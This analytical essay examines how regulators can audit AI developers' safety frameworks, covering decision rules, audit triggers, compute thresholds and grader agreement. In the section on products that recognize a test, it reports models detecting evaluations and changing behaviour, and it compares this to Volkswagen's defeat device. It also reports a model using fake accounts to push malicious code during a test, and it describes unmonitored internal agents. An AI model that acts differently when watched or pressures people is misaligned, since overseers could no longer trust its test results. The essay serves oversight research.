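An agency would reduce the risk by using a rival's model, or an open one on government machines. It could also add known dangerous answers to the material it gives an assistant and count how many the assistant flags. Someone at the agency would still have to recognize a dangerous answer without help to set that test.

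## What a compliance test is and how much contact it needs

How much expertise and access an agency needs depends on what it has to find out. An office with two officials and no engineers can confirm that a developer has published a safety framework, but not that the framework would keep anyone safe, even if the developer answered all its questions. The argument against close checks depends on the premise that a worthwhile check needs deep and continuing access, which may be true of only some checks.

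### The parts of a compliance test

In many safety frameworks, developers promise in some form not to release a model above a stated danger level without stated safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework rules out releasing a model that the company rates as a "high" risk until safeguards are in place.

A more exact promise makes the workings of a test easier to follow. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built two simulated computer networks for models to attack. Suppose a developer promises that if a model can complete both attacks at least once in ten attempts, it will release the model only to vetted customers and will monitor what they do with it. A compliance test of this promise has five parts:

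- The rule is the promise itself, together with the law that makes it binding.
- The criteria are the separate conditions: whether the model can complete both attacks, whether the developer vetted its customers, and whether it monitors them.
- The evidence might be test results, customer records and monitoring logs.
- Somebody decides. This could be the developer's own safety officer, an outside auditor, an official or a judge.
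- The decision rule turns the findings into a verdict. Here the developer has broken its promise if the model can complete both attacks and either safeguard is missing.

Small choices in any of these parts can change the verdict. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, testers let models use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) on each simulated attack, and the best model was still improving when it reached the limit. A developer that stopped at 10 million could truthfully report that its model had failed. The criterion must therefore specify the computing budget as well as the number of attempts.

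The decision rule also has to specify what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. If OpenAI had required proof, the same evidence would have led to a release without the extra safeguards. If the framework doesn't specify this, the choice is left to whoever makes the decision, often under pressure to release.

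### Four questions about one promise

An official could ask whether the developer has a framework, whether it followed the framework, whether the framework is adequate, and whether the risk that remains is acceptable. No law fixes how much contact each question requires, but these are reasonable estimates for the promise about simulated attacks:

| Question | Who must talk to whom | How often |
|---|---|---|
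| Does the framework exist? | Nobody. An official reads the developer's website. | Once a year and after each change |
| Did the developer follow it? | An auditor talks to the staff who ran the tests, approved the release and operate the safeguards. | A few days for each release |
| Is it adequate? | Specialists in hacking and AI testing talk to the developer's engineers, and to other developers' engineers for comparison. | Several weeks at first, then whenever models or testing methods change a lot |
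| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Whoever has authority to accept the risk hears from the specialists, the developer and people who might suffer the harm. | Before each major release or expansion of use |

Checking that a framework exists takes almost no discretion. SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs, so anyone can check. But a developer could set its danger level far too high and still pass this check. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) graded the law against ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and asked whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

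Whether a developer followed its framework is often a question of fact, which an auditor can check by, for example, comparing the date of a test with the date of a release. The first public dispute of this kind under SB 53, however, was mostly about the meaning of a sentence. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but that it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report on the same model.

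OpenAI thus wrote the promise, interpreted it, and published the interpretation along with the product it applied to. The company may well have intended that interpretation from the start. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance with a framework, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, but it is hard to prove that a company misled anyone about a sentence with two reasonable meanings. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If California's courts treated frameworks the same way, developers would have a strong reason to write clearly, and officials would not need long conversations with them about what they meant.

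Judging whether a promise is adequate requires knowledge of the subject. UK AISI cautions that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Completing both attacks therefore shows that a model threatens poorly defended systems, but is weaker evidence that it threatens a well-defended bank. One specialist might conclude that the danger level in the promise is too low, while another might think it too high because a model that can complete only one of the attacks could still cripple a hospital. They could not settle this from the framework's text, so they would have to run the model themselves and question the engineers who know it best.

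Even perfect information would not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model with unusual hacking ability, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, but did not think they posed significant risks in a model with that level of ability. Even if an outside specialist confirmed every word, somebody would still have to decide whether the public should bear a very low but rising risk. Zvi Mowshowitz asks in thezvi who will audit such reports and who will decide whether they are good enough. SB 53 does not require any official to accept the risk before a release, so in practice the developer makes that decision for the public.

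This last decision, how much risk to accept, involves the most discretion. It need not require more contact with developers than the others, because a government can make it once, in public, for a whole industry. The American nuclear regulator did so in 1986, when it set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Officials could not simply copy this goal for AI, because nobody can yet confidently calculate a comparable figure for a model.

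### Rules, standards and the need to talk

Lawyers distinguish rules, which set out in advance what people must do, from standards, which leave some of that for an official or judge to decide afterwards. The promise about simulated attacks is close to a rule, while a promise to release models only with "appropriate safeguards" is a standard.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because the author has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later. The better choice therefore depends on how often people will apply the law. Let F be the extra cost of writing a rule, and let s be the saving each time somebody applies the rule instead of the standard. After n uses, the rule is cheaper overall if

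n > F/s.

If officials spend an extra $4 million finding out which level of hacking ability is dangerous, and the resulting rule saves $400,000 in arguments over each release, the savings cover the extra spending after ten releases. The leading developers together release more than ten models a year.

But a rule about AI may not last for ten releases. No model had completed "Cooling Tower", the harder of the two simulated attacks, until a version of Mythos Preview did. As other models catch up, a danger level that once covered only the most capable model will also cover ordinary ones, and somebody will have to write a new rule. If that happens after six releases, the standard would have been cheaper. Rapid progress is therefore an argument for standards, though agencies can weaken this argument by keeping the duty in the law and updating the numbers themselves.

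Kaplow also separates this choice from the choice between simple and complex laws. A ten-page specification of how to run a hacking test is complicated, but it is still a rule, and a developer could follow it without contacting the regulator. Lawmakers can therefore require thorough checks without making them vague.

Standards lead to more contact between developers and officials because neither can apply them alone. A developer cannot tell from the word "appropriate" whether its safeguards will satisfy an official, so it asks before spending money on them. The official cannot answer without knowing why the developer chose those safeguards and what stronger ones would cost. The developer knows these costs and the official doesn't, which gives the developer a reason to exaggerate them. After several years of this, the official will probably understand the developer's side better than anyone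 else's. Chief Justice Burger had the same worry about officials who would have to keep judging the worth of churches' charitable work.

An agency can avoid much of the private conversation with developers by answering their questions in public. If it publishes each interpretation and applies it to all developers, they do not each need a separate discussion, and critics can object to an answer that seems too generous.

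### One framework for the law and another for the company

An auditor needs the right document as well as clear wording. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic says it reflects what the company considers best practice even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". Mowshowitz takes the two documents as evidence that Anthropic will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if necessary. He thinks xAI or Meta could also game a mandatory risk report without much difficulty.

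Anthropic has published both a compliance framework and a voluntary policy, and there is an innocent reason for having two documents. California can fine a developer for breaking a promise in its compliance framework, so a cautious lawyer would remove any promise the company might not keep. A separate voluntary policy lets the company make more ambitious commitments without risking a fine. But the law then doesn't cover some of the most useful commitments. Anthropic produced its candid report on Mythos Preview under the voluntary policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions of that policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but the company was free to make them even if they weren't.

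Suppose the developer in the example had a second, internal policy with a different danger level, and its staff used that one to approve releases. If the internal policy were stricter, an auditor of the public framework would find full compliance but learn little about how the company makes decisions. If it were laxer, the company might break its public promise without anyone outside noticing. An auditor could check for a second policy by asking for the one staff consulted when they approved the last release, which takes one meeting and a few documents. Lawmakers could go further and require developers to disclose every policy that governs a release and explain any differences between them.

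### Models that change after the test

An auditor with the right document and a clear rule may still have tested the wrong model. In UK AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed one of the simulated attacks, on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. That attack has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The model never completed Cooling Tower, so under the promise in the example, its developer could have released it to anyone.

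UK AISI then received a newer version of the same model. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, which would have triggered both safeguards. Anthropic gave this newer version to selected partners on April 7, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). METR had the same trouble, having evaluated an early version during a limited period in March, according to Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* (thezvi).

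Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck. If the two versions had been equally good at Cooling Tower, all three successes would still have gone to the newer one about one time in ten. But Epoch AI, which compared models on about fifteen sets of hacking tests, also found the released version much stronger than the early one, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The remedy is to test the version that the company will release, and to test again if the company trains the model further. Developers will not like this, because they would have to leave a finished model unchanged while the testers worked. Officials would also need some assurance that the tested and released versions were identical. There are technical methods for checking this that don't rely on the company's word.

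Some models are never released. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's risk report of August 2026 described a model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest public model in June, and that the company intended only for its own use. The company's report also listed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A promise about releases would not cover such a model, even though it could be stolen, escape the company's control, or help build a more dangerous successor.

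Lawmakers could close the gap by replacing "release" with "use" in the promise, but this would make the check much more intrusive. A release is a public event with a date, but internal use may begin when one engineer starts a program, and an official would learn of it only from the company's records or staff.

### Products that recognize a test

For several years up to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed official emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. It relied on signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

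Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to ordinary cars and driving them around. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road, although it had passed in the laboratory. The company offered technical explanations for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models.

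Researchers and regulators caught Volkswagen without working inside the company for years. The researchers measured the cars' emissions in conditions that the software did not recognize as a test, and the regulators had the power to stop sales. This is some evidence that a good check does not need deep and continuing access, at least where a harm can be measured from outside.

AI models can also recognize tests, even if their developers don't intend them to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

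A model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it otherwise would, so the 96% is not a rate of cheating. Anthropic tried to get closer to that rate by using tools that read a model's internal activity and having a judge score how strongly awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the awareness affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by a critic writing as cheema (2026), objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

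A model that reasons that it may be in a test could look safer or more dangerous than it is, unlike Volkswagen's software, which could only make the cars look cleaner. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports OpenAI's finding that models which reason more about how they are being graded heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A model might ignore a warning in a test because it treats nothing there as real.

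This has already led to a disagreement between a developer and its tester. During a UK AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and UK AISI agree that it was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized the test. An official who had to approve one of these models could not tell from its good results which explanation was right.

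More realistic tests should help, but the incident also shows that a test can harm real people if it reaches the real internet. Testers can instead measure how well a model tells a test from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated job as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They separately analyzed how well the models could distinguish evaluations from real use. A law could require both results to be reported together, so that officials would give less weight to good behavior by a model that easily recognizes tests.

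Checking records of real use would be the nearest equivalent to driving the Volkswagens on the road. To test the promise in the example, an auditor could take a random sample of customers' requests to the model and check whether the monitoring caught the dangerous ones. The auditor would need continuing access to data, but not much time with the developer's staff.

### Fresh checks or permanent supervision

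A single check before release cannot cover a model that changes later, does its riskiest work inside the company or behaves differently when tested. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also considers testing before deployment necessary, but would make other measures central to control, including gradual deployment, live data from use and repeated authorization.

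Repeated checks do not have to become permanent supervision. A law could list the events that trigger a new one. For the promise in the example, they might be:

- further training or new tools that raise the model's score on a short standard test by a set amount
- any change to the vetting or monitoring of customers
- the first use of a more capable model inside the company
- an incident in which a model did something its developer had ruled out
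- six months without a check

If these events led to six checks a year, each lasting five working days, the auditors would spend 30 days a year at the company, compared with about 250 for an inspector stationed there. The auditors could also change from one check to the next. Each would then have less time to grow attached to the company, but every new team would spend part of its five days learning how the company works.

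Most of these triggers depend on somebody noticing an event and reporting it. A developer may sincerely regard a change as too small to mention. Incidents will also become harder to notice if models become harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the relevant properties are weakening faster than they had expected. Only the six-month limit would apply even if a company reported nothing.

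Surprise visits would catch some of what the company fails to report. If auditors come on 12 random days a year and always recognize a violation under way, they have about a 64% chance of catching one that lasts 30 days, but only about a 3% chance of catching one that lasts a single day. Such visits are therefore suited to finding lasting problems, such as missing security controls or a disabled monitoring system, but are poor at catching a single reckless experiment.

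A permanent inspector would be on site on the day of that experiment but might miss it, because a company with thousands of employees and many AI agents does far more in a day than one person can watch. Automatic records that staff cannot alter would probably catch more brief violations than an extra inspector would, and a visiting auditor could read them later. Triggered checks with a fixed time limit therefore seem sufficient for promises about released models. The case for a permanent inspector is stronger for unreleased models, because outsiders see no release or customer complaints that might prompt a visit.

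Whoever does the checks also needs a right to come back. UK AISI has no such right. In September 2026 it said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. By October the institute was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

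## Whether tests with several criteria are workable

The promise about simulated attacks has three criteria and one sentence on how an auditor should combine them. Real duties are longer: SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, and auditors in Illinois will have to judge whether a developer substantially complies with a whole statute. A developer might do well on nine subjects and badly on the tenth. Unless somebody has decided beforehand how to judge such a mixed result, the developer and its checker will have to argue over it, and a friendly checker will have plenty of room to be lenient.

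### Four decision rules

Most decision rules take one of these forms:

- Pass all. The company must meet every criterion.
- Pass any. Meeting one criterion is enough. This makes sense when the criteria are different ways of showing the same thing, as when a traveller can prove her age with a passport or a driving licence.
- Weighted score. Each criterion earns points and the company needs a certain total, so a good mark on one can make up for a bad mark on another.
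- Overall judgement. Somebody considers all the findings and decides without a formula.

Every criterion gives the checker another chance to make a mistake, and the decision rule determines how much the mistakes matter. Suppose an AI law has five criteria: the developer secured its model weights, ran the tests it promised, vetted its customers, monitored their use of the model and reported incidents. On each criterion, the checker wrongly fails a compliant developer 5% of the time and catches a real breach 80% of the time. Assume for now that a mistake on one criterion doesn't make a mistake on another more likely.

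Under "pass all", a compliant company has to get through five tests, each with a 95% chance of success:

0.95^5 = 0.774.

The checker therefore wrongly fails 22.6% of compliant companies. A company with one breach passes only if the checker misses the breach and makes no false accusation on the other four criteria. The chance of that is 0.20 × 0.95^4, or about 16%.

Lawmakers who find 22.6% too harsh might let a company pass with four criteria out of five, which is the same as a weighted score with equal weights and a pass mark of 80%. A compliant company then fails only if the checker wrongly fails it on at least two criteria, which happens 2.3% of the time. But a company with one breach passes about 85% of the time, because the rule allows one failure even when the checker has correctly found the breach. Under "pass any", which is more lenient still, a company in breach of all five criteria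 would pass two times in three, since the checker would have to catch every breach to fail it.

A better compromise is to keep "pass all" but retest any failed criterion and count the failure only if the company fails again. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, the chance of a false failure on one criterion drops from 5% to 0.25%.

| Decision rule | Compliant company wrongly fails | Company with one breach passes |
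|---|---|---|
| Pass all five | 22.6% | 16% |
| Pass at least four | 2.3% | 85% |
| Pass any | almost never | almost always |
| Pass all five, with a second test of any failed criterion | 1.2% | 36% |

The gain from a second test is clearest when most companies comply. If a checker assessed 90 compliant companies and ten with one breach each, under "pass all" it would fail about 20 of the compliant companies and eight of the others, so most of the failures would be mistakes. With a second test, it would fail about one compliant company and six of the others.

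In practice the errors will not be independent, because the same auditor usually judges all five criteria from records that the same company keeps. If the errors always occurred together, a compliant company would fail either all five criteria or none, and every rule in the table would wrongly fail 5% of compliant companies. That makes "pass all" look better, but it also makes bad companies harder to detect. If a company had three breaches, a checker would miss all of them only 0.8% of the time with independent errors, but 20% of the time if the errors always occurred together, the same as for a single breach.

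Boeing described its MCAS software as not critical to safety, and one misleading account like that could undermine several checks at once. Ten criteria that all depend on the developer's own logs may be little better than one. Lawmakers who want more protection should therefore look for new sources of evidence before they add more criteria.

### Three vague criteria in the church cases

The test in *Lemon v. Kurtzman* required a law to meet all three of its criteria. The law had to have a secular purpose, its main effect could neither advance nor inhibit religion, and it had to avoid excessive entanglement between government and religion.

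Judges understood how to combine the test's parts, but their rulings were still hard to predict. In 1975 the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania lend textbooks to pupils at religious schools but stopped it from lending the schools maps. Critics often asked about atlases, which are books of maps. Two years later the Court let Ohio send public staff into religious schools to diagnose speech problems but required the therapy to take place elsewhere. In 1980 a majority of the justices admitted that their approach "sacrifices clarity and predictability for flexibility".

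On one day in June 2005, the Court struck down Ten Commandments displays in two Kentucky courthouses and upheld a Ten Commandments monument outside the Texas Capitol, both by five votes to four. The majority in the Kentucky case relied on the "purpose" part of the *Lemon* test, while four of the five justices who upheld the Texas monument found the test unhelpful. By then, litigants could not be sure the Court would use the test at all.

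The Supreme Court ended the *Lemon* test in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022). A public school district in Washington State had suspended a football coach who prayed on the field after games, because it feared that allowing the prayers would breach the Establishment Clause. The Court ruled 6–3 for the coach. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Court had "long ago abandoned" *Lemon*, and told judges to look at historical practices and understandings instead.

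The problems with the *Lemon* test seem to have come mostly from its vague wording and little from its having several parts, although it is often cited as a warning against multi-part tests. Judges had no scale for measuring a "main effect" or "excessive" entanglement, and no agreed evidence for proving either. The Supreme Court held that New York's monthly visits were excessive entanglement in 1985 and acceptable in 1997, although neither the visits nor the word "excessive" had changed. The appeal to history that replaced *Lemon* is closer to a single criterion, but judges can disagree just as easily about which historical practices count. For AI law, the main concern is therefore vague criteria such as "appropriate safeguards", which would be unpredictable even as the only criterion in a test.

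### One bank and two examiners

American bank examiners use a multi-part test far more often than judges do. They rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on the six components of the CAMELS system: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The examiner then gives an overall rating on the same scale. To set it, the examiner decides how much each component matters for that bank, with special attention to management, rather than averaging the six scores.

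State and federal examiners take turns at many banks that have a state charter, at intervals fixed by law. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank. Neither the bank nor the examiner chooses when the turn changes, so a difference in ratings is unlikely to reflect a change in the bank. The sample covered state banks with assets below $10 billion and ratings of 3 or better between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

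The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading more often. The stricter examiners also seem to have been more accurate, since banks whose state examiners were unusually lenient compared with federal ones were more likely to get into severe distress later.

The two sides were applying identical criteria. Agarwal and colleagues trace the gap to differences in staff and money, and to how much each regulator cared about the local economy. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the hope of a job at a bank. (Three of the four also wrote the 2014 study of regulators' careers, which came to a similar view of the revolving door.)

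Concern for the local economy is a shared aim, one of the five channels of entanglement. A state official who wants the town's bank to keep lending has a reason to go easy on it. This is some of the better evidence that entanglement can weaken a check without corruption, though the difference in resources makes it hard to say how much of the gap entanglement explains.

The rotation is also worth copying, because without it nobody could have told whether a lenient rating came from the examiner or the bank. Two audit firms could take turns auditing each AI developer, and officials could compare their findings after a few years. With only a handful of large developers, the comparison would be much cruder than one based on thousands of banks, but it might still show a gap as large as the one between state and federal examiners.

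The Federal Reserve has changed its decision rule for the largest American bank groups. It rates each group on three components, and a group used to need adequate ratings on all three to count as "well managed", a status that makes it easier to expand. Since November 2025 a group can have one deficient component and keep the status, unless the deficiency falls in the worst category. The arithmetic above implies that after such a change, fewer sound banks will fail the test because of an examiner's mistake, and more banks with one real weakness will pass.

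### The nuclear regulator's matrix

Until 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave power plants periodic grades in a few broad areas, and plant owners complained that the grades were subjective. The commission replaced the grades with a system that assigns a color to each inspection finding and each measured indicator of a plant's performance. Green is the least serious, followed by white, yellow and red. For many findings about the reactor, the color depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. White begins at an increase of one in a million, yellow at one in 100,000 and red at one in 10,000.

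A published table, the action matrix, then connects combinations of colors to responses:

- If everything is green, the plant gets the normal inspections.
- One or two white findings bring an extra inspection of their causes.
- A yellow finding, or several white ones in the same area of safety, brings a broader inspection.
- A red finding, or serious problems that persist or spread, brings a searching review of the whole plant and the attention of the agency's top managers.
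- If performance becomes unacceptable, the agency does not let the plant run.

The matrix specifies in advance what officials do when a company fails part of the test, which SB 53 leaves open. It also protects the checker's independence, because an inspector who has grown fond of a plant's managers can't quietly choose a milder response to a yellow finding. The inspector could still argue that the finding was only white, and owners have good reason to press for that too, so much of the dispute becomes about which color to assign. This is still an improvement, because engineers can at least check each other's estimates of risk.

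Good rules for combining criteria do not help with a problem that nobody has found. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid while the plant's indicators were green.

AI regulators could copy the fixed responses fairly soon, but not the color grades. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a broken pump adds to the chance of an accident, but nobody can do the same for a missing safeguard on an AI model. An AI matrix would have to use cruder grades, based for example on whether a safeguard was weaker than promised or missing altogether, and for how long.

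### Which AI developers a law covers

The law has to define which companies it covers before anyone can test their compliance, and deciding whether a company is covered is also a test with criteria and a decision rule. The EU and California combine their criteria in opposite ways.

The EU AI Act places its heavier duties on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has it if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the threshold in Article 51 that Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes. This threshold decides most cases, but officials can depart from it in both directions. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold using criteria in an annex to the Act. These include the model's size, training data, computing used, types of input and output,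 evaluation results, and numbers of business and other users. The Act doesn't assign weights to these criteria, so the Commission has to make an overall judgement.

California's test is closer to one that requires a developer to meet every criterion. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that exceed both 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). A company is exempt from most of the law if it stays below either threshold, so each added condition makes the law narrower. In the EU, by contrast, an added criterion gives officials another reason to regulate a model.

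California also made its thresholds harder to correct. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition to the bill, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must assess the definitions each year and recommend updates, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, but its recommendations do not change the definitions by themselves. Ziosi and the other Carnegie contributors still count which companies to cover among the choices California faces in carrying out the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that the thresholds create a regulatory cliff. A company with $490 million in revenue would have a reason not to grow past $500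 million.

When legislators chose these thresholds, many people worried that they would eventually cover too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

California's threshold turned out to have the opposite problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay on how to slow AI development, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many of the models used considerably fewer, and some of them had advanced the frontier. The count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's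 largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26.

If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough. But the law requires transparency reports only for models above it. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently. That would count against the accusation that the company wants rules that burden only its rivals.

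Computing power remains a useful criterion because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and cannot easily cut the amount without making the model worse, other things being equal. But training methods have changed quickly. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that training a model to reason often adds more ability per operation than other late-stage training, and that developers also use computing power for methods that the usual count leaves out. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and having some way to update it. The EU's design fits that advice fairly well. California's design also uses a threshold as a filter, but only the legislature can change it.

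### How far graders agree

Judging the quality of a safety framework is much harder than counting computing operations, which anyone with the records can do. Researchers' attempts to judge frameworks show that the results depend heavily on the choice of criteria.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

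However, a total score can hide a serious gap. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, and a company can offset that zero in a weighted score with good marks elsewhere. The criteria also measure whether a framework contains a commitment, which is easier to judge than whether the commitment is good. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement.

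Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard that grades developers' safety practices more broadly, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%. Both may have graded carefully, since they were measuring somewhat different things. But if a law had set the pass mark at 15%, Meta would have passed or failed depending on whose criteria lawmakers adopted.

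Even people who use the same criteria can disagree badly about quality. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured this with research proposals in AI safety. They had an AI model write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone, then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig, Joren and Benton measured agreement by how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals.

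Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all judgements afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for the 65 of 353 comparisons that a researcher judged with strong confidence after discussion. For the final test of 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, and estimated agreement at 77%.

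The designers of a benchmark can discard cases that experts are unsure about. A regulator can't, because companies with middling frameworks also need a verdict. Still, 53% would be too pessimistic an estimate for AI audits, because it is far easier to judge whether a developer ran a promised test than which research idea is better. The figure is a reason for caution about questions like "are these safeguards adequate?", where experts have to predict what will work.

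Graders disagreed to a similar degree in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which also asked people to choose between research proposals. Their agreement was 0.238, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Yet leaving out any one grader did not change the ranking of the four AI models that had written the proposals. Combining many unreliable judgements can therefore produce a stable ranking, which is useful for public scorecards but does little to protect a company that faces a fine over one judgement.

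AI graders are not yet reliable enough to apply tests with several criteria. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most others did about as well as chance. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

### Uncertain judgements or stale numbers

The evidence so far gives some support to TechNet's complaint about subjective determinations. Judges, bank examiners and AI researchers have all reached inconsistent results when applying multi-part tests that leave a lot to judgement.

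The obvious alternative to using several criteria is one number that everyone can check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came close to proposing this in November 2026 when he suggested that developers adopt common limits based largely on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

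Kaplan welcomed the idea but found that loss often diverged from an index that combines many tests of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects developers who face such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which loss does not measure.

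Developers' loss figures are also hard to compare in practice, because developers divide text into fragments in different ways and use different data, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. None of this refutes Pachocki, who wanted to use loss alongside other measurements, but it is a strong argument against using loss alone.

Other single measures have become less useful in the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that models reach the top of most AI benchmarks within years or even months. The paper combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can add hard tests as the old ones become too easy. A company would find this weighted score harder to game than any single benchmark, whereas the German banks that underestimated their borrowers' risk had only one figure to get wrong.

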